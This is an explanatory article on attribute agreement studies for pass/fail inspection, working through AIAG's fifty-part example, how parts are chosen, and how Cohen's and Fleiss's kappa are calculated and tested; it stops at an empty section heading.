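# Attribute agreement studies: how consistently inspectors judge the same parts

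## Pass/fail inspection as a measurement

In an attribute agreement study, several inspectors judge the same parts several times without knowing which ones they have already seen, and an analyst counts how often the verdicts match. Factories run these studies wherever a person, or a gauge with only two readings, sorts products into good and bad. An "attribute" here is a property that an inspector records as a category instead of a number on a scale.

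Suppose an inspector passes a part in the morning, then sees it again in the afternoon, doesn't recognise it, and fails it. The part has not changed, so one of the two verdicts is wrong. In ordinary production the part would have been inspected only once, and nobody would have known that the verdict could have gone the other way, or how far to trust it.

The car industry's reference manual on the subject, *Measurement Systems Analysis* (2010) from the trade body Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), contains a worked example with illustrative data. Three inspectors each judge fifty parts three times, and a part is acceptable if a certain dimension is between 0.45 and 0.55. Part 6 measures 0.545, just inside the upper limit, so it should pass. Inspectors A and B each pass it twice and then fail it, while inspector C passes it once and fails it twice. Five of the nine verdicts are therefore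 correct.

### What the verdict measures

Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens (2015), in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, argue that sorting items into two groups is a form of measurement, provided the sorter is trying to capture a property that the item really has and that nobody observes directly. The verdict is then a measurement of that property, and it can be wrong. If nobody has defined what counts as a defect, the item has no true state to compare the verdict with, so it makes no sense to call the verdict wrong. Danila, MacKay and Steiner (2014), in *Discussion of “The Statistical Evaluation of Categorical Measurements”*, give the example of blank credit cards, which an operator checks by eye for scratches, bleeding colours and missing letters. Any one of these makes the card defective, and the operator can be wrong only because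 someone has set that standard.

Danila and colleagues also describe each part as having its own chance of passing, which is the share of passes it would get over many repeated inspections. A card with a long, deep scratch has a chance near zero, and one with a barely visible scratch may have a chance anywhere between zero and one. The nine verdicts on part 6 suggest a chance slightly above one half, so a single verdict on it is about as informative as a coin toss.

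Most parts are nothing like part 6. On 39 of the fifty, all nine verdicts agree. The other eleven all lie close to one of the two limits, in what quality engineers call the gray zone, the range of borderline items on which verdicts vary. Five of the fifty parts are enough to fix the vocabulary (P stands for pass and F for fail, in the order of the trials, a trial being one complete pass by one inspector through all the parts):

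| Part | Measured value | Reference decision | Inspector A | Inspector B | Inspector C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.477 | pass | P P P | P P P | P P P |
| 36 | 0.543 | pass | P P F | P P P | P F P |
| 6 | 0.545 | pass | P P F | P P F | P F F |
| 34 | 0.4497 | fail | F F P | F F P | F P P |
| 3 | 0.576 | fail | F F F | F F F | F F F |

*Repeatability* is the agreement between one inspector's verdicts on the same part across trials. On part 36, inspector B gives the same verdict in all three trials and A does not. Of the fifty parts, A gives the same verdict in all three trials on 42, B on 45 and C on 40. *Reproducibility* is the agreement between different inspectors on the same part. When verdicts are compared trial by trial, A and B match in 141 of 150 pairs, and A and C in 135. The share of pairs that match is the *observed agreement*, which is 94% for A and B.

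The *reference decision* is the verdict that the analyst takes as correct. In the example, it comes from measuring each part with a better instrument. Where no instrument will do, as with the credit cards, AIAG recommends having experts decide beforehand which samples are good. Inspector C passes part 34 twice although it is defective, and each of those passes is a *false acceptance*, or miss. C also fails part 6 twice although it is good, and each of those failures is a *false rejection*, or false alarm. False acceptances harm the customer and false rejections harm the producer, which is why Danila and colleagues also call the probabilities of these errors the customer's risk and the producer's risk. To calculate the two error rates, analysts divide false acceptances by the number of verdicts on defective items and false rejections by the number of verdicts on good ones.

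*Prevalence* is the share of items that are truly defective, two of the five in the table and 16 of the fifty in the full example. It describes the parts and would be the same if different people inspected them. Erdmann and colleagues stress this because the overall rejection rate, which a factory sees every day, mixes prevalence with the inspectors' errors. If 10% of parts are defective and an inspector errs 5% of the time on both good and defective parts, the inspector rejects 14% of all parts, and about a third of the rejected parts are good.

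Prevalence also decides what a verdict is worth, even when the inspector's skill stays fixed. In the fifty-part example B issues 47 rejections and 45 of them are right. AIAG then asks what B's rejections would mean in a much better process, one in which only 0.27% of parts are defective. B fails 93.8% of defective parts and 2.0% of good ones, so

$$P(\text{defective} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.938 \times 0.0027}{0.938 \times 0.0027 + 0.020 \times 0.9973} \approx 0.11.$$

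Eight or nine of every ten parts that B rejects would be perfectly good.

The reference decision can also be wrong. In AIAG's own table, parts 22 and 26 measure 0.5456 and 0.5472, which is within the stated upper limit of 0.55, but both are listed as unacceptable, apparently by accident. Correcting those two entries lowers inspector A's false acceptance rate from 6.3% to 2.4% and raises the false rejection rate from 4.9% to 8.3%, even though A's verdicts stay the same. AIAG defines a true value as "unknown and unknowable" and a reference value as its surrogate, whose accuracy depends on the people and instruments that produced it.

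### Why the method for continuous readings does not carry over

For instruments that give a number, quality engineers have a standard procedure, the gauge repeatability and reproducibility study, or gauge R&R. Several inspectors measure the same parts several times, and the analyst treats every reading as a sum:

$$\text{reading} = \text{overall mean} + \text{part} + \text{inspector} + \text{repeat error}.$$

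The inspector term is a constant bias, high or low, and the repeat error is the variation that remains when the same person measures the same part again. If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the total variance, and the analyst can calculate each term's share. In AIAG's example of this method, three inspectors measure ten parts three times each. Inspector C's readings average 0.44 lower than A's, while A's three readings of the first part range from 0.29 to 0.64. The variances are 1.086 for the parts (92.2% of the total), 0.051 for the inspectors (4.4%) and 0.040 for repeat error (3.4%), so most of the variation comes from real differences between parts. A large repeat error suggests a worn gauge or a loose clamp, while a large inspector term suggests poor training or a dial that people read differently.

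Pass/fail studies are also called gage R&R studies. Minitab, in *What is an attribute agreement analysis (also called attribute gage R&R study)?*, uses the two terms interchangeably. The usual gage R&R arithmetic is harder to apply to pass/fail results because they are recorded as zeros and ones, which are neither continuous nor normally distributed. Hamaguchi, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2012), in *A Note on Application of Measurement Precision for Binary Data*, point out that ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, assumes readings that are both.

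If a pass is coded as 1 and a fail as 0, the variance of repeated verdicts on a part is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the part's chance of passing. The variance is zero for a part that always passes and reaches its maximum of 0.25 for a part that passes half the time. Repeat error therefore depends on which parts are in the study, so it can't be treated as a property of the inspector that stays roughly constant from part to part. Errors on a good part also can't cancel out, as errors on a scale do, because they can only turn a pass into a fail.

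AIAG points out that if the fifty parts had come from a process good enough to keep them all out of the gray zone, the same three inspectors would have made no errors and would have appeared flawless in the study. De Mast, Erdmann and Van Wieringen (2011), in *Measurement system analysis for binary inspection*, trace this problem to dividing a continuous property into two categories. When scratches are classed only as "too long" or "acceptable", some defective parts are barely defective and others grossly so, and their error rates differ. Many statistical methods assume that all defective parts have the same error rate.

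Some statisticians still apply the old method to pass/fail data. Hamaguchi and colleagues describe a 2006 proposal by Wilrich to treat the zeros and ones as if they were continuous and compute the variances in the usual way. This is easier to defend for laboratories that all test identical samples, the setting Wilrich had in mind, than for inspectors who judge fifty different parts. It is more common to count matches instead of computing variances. Langton and co-workers did this for laboratory tests in 2002, using "accordance" for the probability that two results from the same laboratory match and "concordance" for the same probability across laboratories. Counting matches changes the meaning of repeatability from an amount of variation, where less is better, to an amount of agreement, where more is better.

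De Mast and Van Wieringen (2007), in *Measurement system analysis for categorical data*, likewise hold that gauge R&R does not apply to unordered categories, and they develop the agreement method and its index, kappa, as the replacement. Van Wieringen and van den Heuvel (2005), in *A comparison of methods for the evaluation of binary measurement systems*, found no universally accepted counterpart of gauge R&R for two-valued data. They preferred a latent class model, which estimates error rates from repeated verdicts when the parts' true state is unknown.

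### Consistent and wrong

Counting how often decisions match doesn't show whether they are correct, whichever index is used. Suppose two inspectors both believe that the upper limit in AIAG's example is 0.57 instead of 0.55, and apply it consistently. They would agree with themselves and each other on every part in every trial. They would get a perfect score in a study without reference decisions, even though they would pass the four parts that measure between 0.55 and 0.57 in every trial.

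When two inspectors disagree about a part that is either good or defective, exactly one of them is wrong. When they agree, both may be right or both wrong. In AIAG's data, A and B disagree nine times, so at least nine of their 300 verdicts are wrong. By the manual's reference decisions, thirteen are. The other four errors come from the third trial, when both inspectors failed the good part 6 and passed the defective part 34, and these verdicts count as two matches. Four hidden errors is not many, but these inspectors have no shared misconception. If they had one, the hidden errors could far outnumber the visible ones. AIAG therefore treats agreement between inspectors as a necessary check that doesn't establish how well they sort good parts from bad, and it also compares each inspector with the reference.

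Inspectors can apply the right standard and still agree on the wrong result. Two inspectors working under the same bad lamp will miss the same faint scratches. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) makes this point about tests in which an AI agent serves a simulated customer. If the simulated customer behaves unlike real ones, graders may agree completely about how well the agent did and still be measuring the wrong thing.

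### Origins

The statistics came from psychology and psychiatry, where two clinicians may give one patient different diagnoses and no instrument can show which is right. Jacob Cohen, of New York University, introduced kappa in 1960 as a measure of agreement between two raters that discounts the matches expected by chance. Joseph Fleiss, a biostatistician at New York State's Department of Mental Hygiene, extended it in 1971 to more than two raters. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews many other variants.

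The car industry came to these studies later and by a different route. Chrysler, Ford and General Motors each had their own rules for how suppliers should check their measurements, so a supplier to all three had to follow three sets of rules. In 1990 the companies agreed on a joint manual, which AIAG published that October and revised in 1995, 2002 and 2010. Kappa seems to have been added in the third edition, AIAG's *Measurement Systems Analysis* (2002). The best evidence is a complaint on the Elsmar quality forum, where a user called YKT asked whether auditors would really insist on the new edition's method, which used cross-tabulations and kappa, when the old one had only looked for discrepancies between inspectors' readings.

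The same problem arises when people grade the work of AI agents. Each label is one person's judgment, and a colleague, or the same person a week later, might have given the opposite one. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating such agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement.

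## How an attribute agreement study is run

AIAG's fifty-part example is set in a factory where about 13% of the parts come out too large or too small, so someone has to sort them. The team has chosen a go/no-go gauge, which compares each part with the two size limits and gives only a pass or a fail. Before trusting the gauge, the team wants to know how much the verdicts vary.

A study with fifty parts, three inspectors and three trials requires 450 inspections, which take a lot of working time. iSixSigma, a website for quality practitioners, suggests first checking whether there is a problem at all. In its example, staff enter a code in a database for every defect. An audit of 100 recent entries shows roughly how many codes are wrong, with a margin of about six percentage points if 90% are right, and which people and codes account for most of the errors. An agreement study can then concentrate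 on those people and codes.

### The procedure

The team starts by choosing parts. In AIAG's example, about a quarter of them are at or near the lower limit and another quarter are at or near the upper limit, where wrong verdicts are most likely. If such parts are hard to make, AIAG accepts a smaller share, though this makes the results more variable. If nobody can make them, AIAG advises the team to reconsider pass/fail gauging for that process.

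The team also decides in advance how many parts, inspectors and trials to use. A critical dimension requires more parts or more trials, while heavy or bulky parts may mean using fewer parts and more trials. The inspectors should be people who normally do the job, and they should each follow their usual procedure even if it differs from the others', because those differences are part of what the study measures.

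The reference decision comes next. AIAG's team had its parts measured only after the inspectors had finished and the analyst had compared their verdicts with each other. That order does no harm when a measuring machine supplies the reference, because the reading does not depend on anybody's verdict. But experts who already know how the inspectors voted may be drawn towards the majority, which would make the inspectors seem more accurate than they are. AIAG advises having experts decide beforehand, which avoids this problem.

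Every part needs a number so that the organiser can record "inspector B, part 4, second trial", but the inspector must not know which numbered part they are judging. The organiser might put the label where the inspector can't see it, or hand over the parts one at a time. The parts also have to stay unchanged throughout the study. If a blank credit card is scratched during its fifth inspection, inspectors who pass it before and fail it afterwards are right both times, but the analyst will count them as inconsistent.

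The order of inspection should be random, and new for each trial. AIAG describes a simple way to do this for gauges that give a number, and it works equally well here. The analyst writes every combination of inspector and part on a slip of paper, from A1 to C50, then draws the 150 slips from a hat one by one to set the order of inspection. All the slips go back in the hat for a new draw before the second and third trials. Because the inspectors take turns in a mixed order, a lamp that dims during the afternoon affects all of them about equally. If A had inspected all fifty parts first and C had gone last, the analyst could have mistaken the effect of the lamp for a difference between A and C.

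After the trials, the analyst counts the parts on which verdicts match. A part counts towards an inspector's self-agreement only if the inspector gave it the same verdict in every trial, and towards the agreement of the whole group only if all nine verdicts are the same. If there are reference decisions, the analyst repeats both counts, including only parts whose verdicts also match the reference.

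### What makes agreement look too high

The secrecy is meant to keep the verdicts independent. If an inspector passes a part half the time, three independent verdicts on it will all match in only 25% of cases (a one-in-eight chance of three passes plus a one-in-eight chance of three fails). An inspector who recognises the part and repeats the first verdict will match every time. If there is a 50% chance of that happening, the match rate rises to 62.5%.

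Memory inflates agreement mainly on borderline parts, because verdicts on clear-cut parts would have matched anyway. Borderline parts give the study most of its information, and inspectors may also remember them best because they hesitated over them. Comparing verdicts with a reference decision helps only a little, because it shows that a repeated verdict is wrong but not that the inspector repeated it from memory.

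To make inspectors less likely to remember their earlier judgments, iSixSigma recommends waiting one to two weeks between trials, changing the order of the items, and using more of them. It gives no figures on how much any of this helps and calls such measures marginally effective at best. If a supervisor tightens the standard during the wait, the analyst will record the change as poor repeatability. Inspectors who discuss a doubtful part between trials will also agree with each other more often than they would on the shop floor.

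People also work differently when they know that someone is testing them. AIAG calls this the Hawthorne effect, after experiments at a Western Electric factory between 1924 and 1932. By its account, the output of five assemblers rose when researchers improved working conditions and kept rising when they made conditions worse. An inspector who knows about the study may look longer at each part, and the study will then measure more careful inspection than usual. Unlike memory, extra care can make the verdicts more accurate as well as more consistent, so comparing them with even a perfect reference won't reveal that the inspector took more care.

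For routine checks after the first study, AIAG suggests blind measurement, in which inspectors work in their normal surroundings without knowing they are being assessed. iSixSigma considers this concealment almost impossible and close to unethical. A factory could partly address this objection by telling inspectors that test parts will appear in their ordinary work, but not when.

### The fifty-part example

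The table gives the raw agreement and 95% confidence intervals from AIAG's example. The intervals show the range of long-run scores compatible with a result from only fifty parts. The last column shows what the scores would have been if the study had stopped after two trials.

| | Parts with the same verdict in all three trials | Share | 95% confidence interval | Share after two trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
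| Inspector A | 42 of 50 | 84% | 71% to 93% | 96% |
| Inspector B | 45 of 50 | 90% | 78% to 97% | 96% |
| Inspector C | 40 of 50 | 80% | 66% to 90% | 86% |
| All three together | 39 of 50 | 78% | 64% to 89% | 80% |

When AIAG compares the verdicts with the reference decisions, the counts stay exactly the same: 42, 45, 40 and 39. Whenever an inspector gave a part the same verdict three times, that verdict was correct, and all 28 wrong verdicts out of 450 fall on the eleven disputed parts. (Kappa also rates the agreement as good.)

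This perfect record depends partly on part 26, one of two good parts that the manual lists as unacceptable, apparently by mistake. Inspector B failed it in all three trials. With the reference corrected, B is consistently wrong about one part, and the number of parts B judged correctly every time falls from 45 to 44. All the errors are still on disputed parts, because A and C each passed part 26 once.

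The percentages also don't show that errors increased with each trial. Judged against the manual's reference decisions, the three inspectors together made two errors in the first trial, eleven in the second and fifteen in the third. The data are illustrative, so the increase needs no explanation, but in a real factory someone should ask whether the inspectors were getting tired or the gauge was wearing. Random ordering spreads a drift evenly over parts and inspectors within a trial, but it can't remove a drift from one trial to the next. The analyst will see that kind of drift only by counting the errors in each trial separately.

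The last column of the table shows why percentages from studies with different numbers of trials aren't comparable. Inspector A's score drops from 96% to 84% when the third trial is added, because every extra trial is another chance to give a rating that doesn't match. SigmaXL, a statistical software maker whose help page uses the same fifty parts, therefore treats these scores as suitable for comparing inspectors within one study but not as absolute measures.

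The alternative is to count each correct verdict separately, which gives A 94.7%, B 96.7% and C 90.0%. AIAG's guideline calls an inspector acceptable at 90% or above and marginal between 80% and 90%, so counting verdicts instead of parts moves A and C from marginal to acceptable. AIAG calls the score effectiveness and defines it as correct decisions divided by opportunities for a decision. Its own table counts parts, although the definition sounds like a count of verdicts.

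Counting verdicts also produces narrower confidence intervals, since each inspector gives 150 verdicts. These intervals partly overstate the precision, because the analyst learns little more from three looks at part 1, which is far from any limit, than from one.

### How many parts are enough

AIAG says only that a study needs "enough" parts. The sample has to be large enough to include some parts in the gray zone. A good process rarely produces such parts, so a random sample has to be larger when the process is better.

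With only fifty parts, each inspector's score has a wide margin of error. AIAG's team notes that each score lies within the confidence intervals of the others and concludes that it can't show any difference between the inspectors. B and C only just meet this test, because B's score of 90% equals, after rounding, the upper end of C's interval. The test is also crude, since all three inspectors judged the same parts. A direct comparison of B and C uses only the seven parts on which one of them wavered and the other did not. C wavered on six of these and B on one. If the two were equally consistent, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight, so this comparison doesn't show a difference either.

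Adding parts narrows the interval around an inspector's score only slowly. For an inspector who matches on 96% of items over two trials, iSixSigma calculates an interval of about 86% to 99.5% with 50 items and about 90% to 99% with 100. It concludes that an analyst with 50 items would struggle to tell a 96% inspector from an 86% one, and with 100 items could only just tell 96% from 88%. In AIAG's data, inspectors A and C matched on exactly 96% and 86% of items after two trials.

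When defects are rare, even larger studies may estimate agreement imprecisely. Erdmann and colleagues simulated 10,000 agreement studies for each of many combinations of sample size, defect rate and inspector skill. In some of these combinations, four inspectors judged 50 items, fewer than 10% of the items were defective, and the inspectors correctly passed more than 90% of the good ones. In almost all such cases, the 95% interval for kappa was more than 0.35 wide. Kappa usually lies between 0 and 1, and they call an estimate this imprecise practically useless.

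### Which parts belong in the study

AIAG gets around the sample-size problem by choosing parts deliberately. Besides taking a quarter of the parts from near each limit, it permits a "salted sample", a random sample to which the team adds parts from the gray zone so that differences between inspectors can appear. Erdmann and colleagues reject this practice and require a random sample from the population that the inspectors will face, however impractical that may be. They list samples drawn from the gray zone among "misconceived" strategies, along with samples that are one-third clearly good, one-third clearly bad and one-third hard to judge. They also object to samples with equal numbers of good and defective items, which several papers on kappa recommend.

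Inspector A's results show what is at stake. A gave the same verdict three times on all 39 undisputed parts but on only three of the eleven disputed ones. If *g* is the share of parts as difficult as those eleven, A's expected self-agreement is

$$\frac{3}{11}\,g + (1 - g).$$

In the study, *g* is 22%, which gives A's reported score of 84%. If half the parts were that difficult, A would score 64%. In a factory where only 2% of parts are that difficult, A would score 98.5%. A's skill is the same in all three cases, so the score depends largely on which parts are chosen.

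Erdmann and colleagues make a similar point with a formula. It treats overall agreement as the average of agreement on good items and agreement on defective ones, weighted by how common each kind is, so a sample with the wrong mix gives the wrong average. They expect the error to be modest for raw agreement and much larger for kappa. That is reasonable if all good parts are about equally easy to judge, and all defective ones are too. When a team fills its sample with borderline parts, raw agreement can also change a lot, as A's scores show.

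One of their examples comes from medicine. Naranjo and co-workers wanted a simple way to judge, in ordinary clinical practice, whether a drug had caused a patient's bad reaction. They tested their method on 63 randomly selected cases published in prestigious journals. Erdmann and colleagues object that published cases may not resemble the ones doctors usually see, so the agreement figures apply only to reactions published in such journals.

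A strictly random sample also has a serious weakness, because a good process yields few defective or borderline parts to test the inspectors on. Suppose the process in AIAG's example improves until only 0.27% of parts are defective. A random sample of fifty would then contain no defective parts 87% of the time. To expect sixteen defective parts, the number in the manual's data set, the team would have to inspect about 5,900 parts, each nine times. AIAG admits that the inspectors would look flawless if the process were slightly better still, with limits about eight standard deviations apart. A random sample would correctly measure their agreement in that factory but give almost no information about how they would handle a borderline part.

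AIAG's general advice on choosing parts explains some of the disagreement. According to AIAG, the sample has to cover everything the process produces when the aim is to control the process, but not when it is to sort individual products. Erdmann and colleagues want to estimate how reliable the verdicts are across a whole population. A factory needs a random sample to find out how often two inspectors would disagree on today's output. If it wants to know whether its inspectors can tell where the limit lies, it needs borderline parts, and the resulting percentage doesn't describe production.

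The manual's example is a compromise, though not quite the one AIAG describes. By the manual's reference decisions, 32% of the parts are defective, compared with the 13% expected from the process. But only ten of the fifty parts are within 0.01 of a limit, well short of a quarter near each limit. A team that followed the same recipe but defined "near" more narrowly would probably have got lower scores from the same inspectors.

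A team can get both answers from a single study if it knows how common borderline parts are in production. The analyst scores the borderline and clear parts separately, then weights the two results by their shares of production, as the formula above does for inspector A. Erdmann and colleagues make a related recommendation that, where a trustworthy reference exists, analysts should drop kappa and estimate the error rates on good and defective items separately. Those rates still depend on how many hard cases the team chose within each group, so adding extra borderline parts to the sample can distort them even when good and defective items are scored separately.

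A supplier can also cheat when choosing the parts. In its advice on gauges that give a number, AIAG warns that a fixed pass mark may tempt suppliers to be "creative", for example by making parts outside the normal range of the process so that the gauge appears better than it is. In a pass/fail study, a supplier can get a similar effect by leaving out parts that are hard to judge. A customer who receives a score of 98% should ask how the supplier chose the parts.

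### Newer manuals

AIAG has not replaced its 2010 edition. Lay (2025), in *AIAG–VDA Convergence*, treats that edition and VDA 5, its counterpart from the German carmakers' association VDA, as parallel standards that the two bodies plan to merge. They have already merged their manuals on failure analysis and on statistical process control. The merged process control manual came out in July 2026, according to AIAG's *International Cooperation for Higher Quality* (2026). The measurement manual is further behind. In June, VDA QMC (2026), the association's quality management centre, expected the formal project application in the third quarter and forecast that the project group would finish at the end of 2027.

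VDA 5 reached its third edition in July 2021. It includes a review of current knowledge on attribute inspection and strategies for harmonisation with AIAG's manual (VDA QMC, 2024). Suppliers who follow AIAG still use its 2010 advice on choosing parts.

A more recent German volume, VDA 5.3, deals with cameras and image-processing software instead of human inspectors. *Schärfer sehen und genauer messen* (Beuth, 2026) describes its approval process for systems that give pass/fail verdicts. The factory first analyses the risks, sets the criteria for approval and defines reference lots, which are sets of test items with known verdicts. If the system does well on these, it receives provisional approval and moves to series production, where it is exposed to the variation of real parts and the factory can refine its definition of a defect. Final approval comes only after that. From the middle risk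 class upwards, the factory must supply statistical evidence and can choose among four methods, including Fleiss's kappa.

This sequence uses both a deliberately assembled sample and ordinary production, one after the other. Cameras have an advantage because engineers can store the test images, alter them to create new defects and run them again without fatigue affecting the results. After approval, the factory keeps checking the system with parts that simulate defects, at intervals that depend on the risk. Doing the same with human inspectors would amount to the blind measurement that AIAG recommends.

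## Calculating kappa

Inspectors A and B gave the same verdict in 141 of 150 pairs, but some of those verdicts would have matched even if neither had looked at the parts. Each inspector passes about two thirds of the parts, so they would often pass the same part by chance. Kappa discounts these chance matches. In an example from *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, two observers agree on 68% of subjects, but unrelated ratings with the same overall frequencies would also agree on 68%.

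### Two inspectors

The calculation starts with a two-by-two table, in which AIAG pairs inspector A's verdicts with inspector B's trial by trial. The numbers in brackets are the counts expected by chance.

| | B fails | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 44 (15.7) | 6 (34.3) | 50 |
| A passes | 3 (31.3) | 97 (68.7) | 100 |
| Total | 47 | 103 | 150 |

A fails 50 of the 150 and B fails 47. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, the probability that both fail a part would be the product of those two rates, and likewise for passes. Adding the two products gives the chance agreement:

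$$p_e = \frac{50}{150}\times\frac{47}{150} + \frac{100}{150}\times\frac{103}{150} = 0.562.$$

The observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is (44 + 97)/150 = 0.94. Cohen's kappa is then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.940 - 0.562}{1 - 0.562} = 0.86.$$

Chance would produce about 84 matches, which leaves 66 pairs in which the inspectors could improve on chance. They matched in 57 of those 66, or 86%. Kappa is 1 if the inspectors match every time, 0 if they match only as often as chance would predict, and negative if they match less often than that. Negative values are unusual in practice, according to the statistics package JMP.

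Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if A still rejected parts 50 times and B 47 times, but those rejections fell at random across the parts. The term doesn't imply that either inspector guesses, and both have no trouble with the clear-cut parts.

The same arithmetic works for the other pairs, and for an inspector and the reference decisions.

| Comparison | Matches out of 150 | Chance agreement | Kappa |
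|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 141 | 0.562 | 0.86 |
| A and C | 135 | 0.553 | 0.78 |
| B and C | 136 | 0.560 | 0.79 |
| A and reference | 142 | 0.560 | 0.88 |
| B and reference | 145 | 0.567 | 0.92 |
| C and reference | 135 | 0.558 | 0.77 |

AIAG describes all six kappas as good agreement. Correcting the two apparent mistakes in the reference decisions changes the last three to 0.84, 0.86 and 0.77 and removes most of B's lead over A.

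### Many verdicts on one part

Cohen's formula compares two verdicts at a time. To measure how consistent one inspector is over three trials, an analyst needs the version that Fleiss developed for any number of verdicts. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for kappa statistics for Attribute Agreement Analysis* defines its observed agreement as the share of matching pairs among all the verdicts on a part, averaged over the parts. If a part receives *m* verdicts and *x* of them are passes, that share is

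$$\frac{x(x-1) + (m-x)(m-x-1)}{m(m-1)}.$$

Three verdicts form three pairs. If the inspector gives the same verdict each time, all three pairs match. If one verdict differs from the other two, only one pair matches. Inspector A was consistent on 42 parts and split two to one on the other eight, so

$$p_o = \frac{42 \times 1 + 8 \times \frac{1}{3}}{50} = 0.893.$$

For the chance agreement, Fleiss's method uses a single failure rate for all the verdicts together. A failed a third of them, so

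$$p_e = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = 0.556, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.893 - 0.556}{1 - 0.556} = 0.76.$$

The same calculation gives 0.85 for B and 0.70 for C. AIAG's example calculates kappa only between inspectors and between each inspector and the reference, so it does not show that C's self-agreement falls below the 0.75 that the manual counts as good.

The formula becomes very simple for an inspector who, like A, fails a third of fifty parts over three trials. If the inspector gives conflicting verdicts on *k* parts, kappa is

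$$\kappa = 1 - 0.03k.$$

Each such part therefore costs 0.03, and A's eight parts bring kappa down from 1 to 0.76.

Kappa also has a counterpart in gauge R&R. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, note that kappa is directly analogous to the intraclass correlation, which is the share of total variance that comes from real differences between items. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the variance of all A's verdicts is 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222. The average variance between repeated verdicts on the same part is 0.053, or 24% of the total. The remaining 76% comes from differences between parts and equals A's kappa. In the manual's example with a measuring instrument, the parts accounted for 92%. The two examples use different parts, so they don't allow a fair comparison of the inspector with the instrument, but they give some idea of how much repeat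 error a kappa of 0.76 leaves.

### Which verdicts to pair

Minitab and JMP both measure agreement between inspectors by pooling all the verdicts on each part. Nine verdicts on a part form 36 pairs, 27 from different inspectors and nine from the same inspector. Over the fifty parts, 90.9% of pairs match, chance agreement is 55.9%, and Fleiss's kappa is 0.79.

This number combines repeatability and reproducibility. In the fifty-part data, 91.3% of the pairs between inspectors match, compared with 89.8% of the pairs within an inspector, so the three inspectors agree slightly more with each other than with themselves. If the verdicts are independent, that difference can only be due to chance in the sample. Still, the result suggests that most of the disagreement comes from individual inspectors judging borderline parts inconsistently, not from different ideas about where the limit is.

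An example in ISO's *Selected illustrations of attribute agreement analysis* (2010) has the opposite pattern. Three inspectors each judged twenty liquid crystal displays twice, and none changed a verdict, so each inspector's own kappa is 1. But Fiona passed a bad display both times, and Kaka failed a good one both times. Pooling all six verdicts on each display gives a kappa of 0.86. An analyst who saw only the pooled figures might conclude that the display inspectors had a milder case of the same problem as A, B and C, when in fact each was consistent and they sometimes disagreed with each other.

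AIAG pairs verdicts by trial number, which is arbitrary in a randomised study because A's second look at part 6 is no more related to B's second look than to B's third. B's three trials can be lined up with A's in six ways. Four of them, including AIAG's, give 141 matches and a kappa of 0.86, while the other two give 137 matches and a kappa of 0.80. Comparing each of A's verdicts on a part with each of B's avoids choosing between them and gives a kappa of 0.84. The same method gives 0.79 for A and C and 0.78 for B and C, the reverse of their order under AIAG's pairing.

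Pairing same-numbered trials shows how agreement changes from one trial to the next. A and B agree on all fifty parts in the first trial, so their kappa would have been 1 if the study had stopped there. Kappa falls to 0.82 in the second trial and 0.77 in the third.

Cohen's and Fleiss's formulas also calculate chance agreement differently. Cohen's uses each inspector's own failure rate, while Fleiss's uses the average of the two, which raises chance agreement by half the squared difference between them. For A and B, who fail 33% and 31% of parts, the increase is only 0.0002. If one inspector fails 20% of parts and another fails those same parts plus a further 40% of all parts, they agree on 60% of parts. Cohen's kappa is then 0.29 and Fleiss's is 0.17, because Cohen's formula includes the difference in strictness when calculating chance agreement.

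ISO recommends Cohen's kappa if the study is about particular inspectors, and Fleiss's if the inspectors were chosen at random from a larger group. When there are no reference decisions, it allows Cohen's only for two trials by one inspector, or for one trial by each of two inspectors. AIAG's table doesn't meet that condition because it stacks three trials. Minitab's *What is kappa?* sets the same limits and notes that the program calculates Fleiss's kappa by default. Two factories with identical data could therefore report different values of kappa, so a report should state which formula and which pairs the analyst used.

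### Testing against chance

Software usually prints a p-value next to each kappa. This is the probability of getting a kappa at least as high as the one in the study if the verdicts were unrelated to the parts, so that the true kappa was zero. The software calculates it by dividing kappa by its standard error, which measures how much kappa would vary by chance from one such study to another. A ratio above about 1.64 is significant at the usual 5% level.

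Passing this test requires very little agreement beyond chance. For one inspector who judges fifty parts three times, the standard error is 0.082, so any kappa above about 0.13 is significant. An inspector who failed a third of parts at random would give conflicting verdicts on about 33 of the fifty. If only 28 parts had conflicting verdicts, kappa would be 0.16, which is significant. With all nine verdicts per part, the standard error is 0.024 and a kappa of 0.04 is enough.

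Minitab's *Example of Attribute Agreement Analysis* shows how little the test reveals about ordinary inspectors. Four people at a textile printing company graded fifty fabric samples twice on a five-point scale. Amanda repeated all her grades and Eric repeated 43 of his. Their overall kappas are 1.00 and 0.82, yet both p-values appear as 0.0000, as do all the other kappa p-values in the output. The engineer can rule out that Eric was grading at random, which was probably never in doubt, but the test doesn't show whether changing 7 of 50 grades is acceptable.

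The significance test is more useful in very small studies. AgreeStat's *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients* points out that a kappa of 0.50 is not significant when two raters sort only ten items into two categories. The true value could be zero, even though 0.50 counts as moderate agreement on Landis and Koch's scale. AgreeStat therefore argues for calling any result poor until it passes the test.

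A factory that needs a kappa of at least 0.7 should test against 0.7 rather than zero. This requires a different standard error, because verdicts that depend on the parts vary differently from random ones. *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) gives one formula for testing against zero and another for confidence limits, and corrects earlier formulas whose results were usually too large. *CATEKAPPA* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a free program that calculates how many items a study needs to show that kappa exceeds a chosen minimum.

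### Where the cut-offs come from

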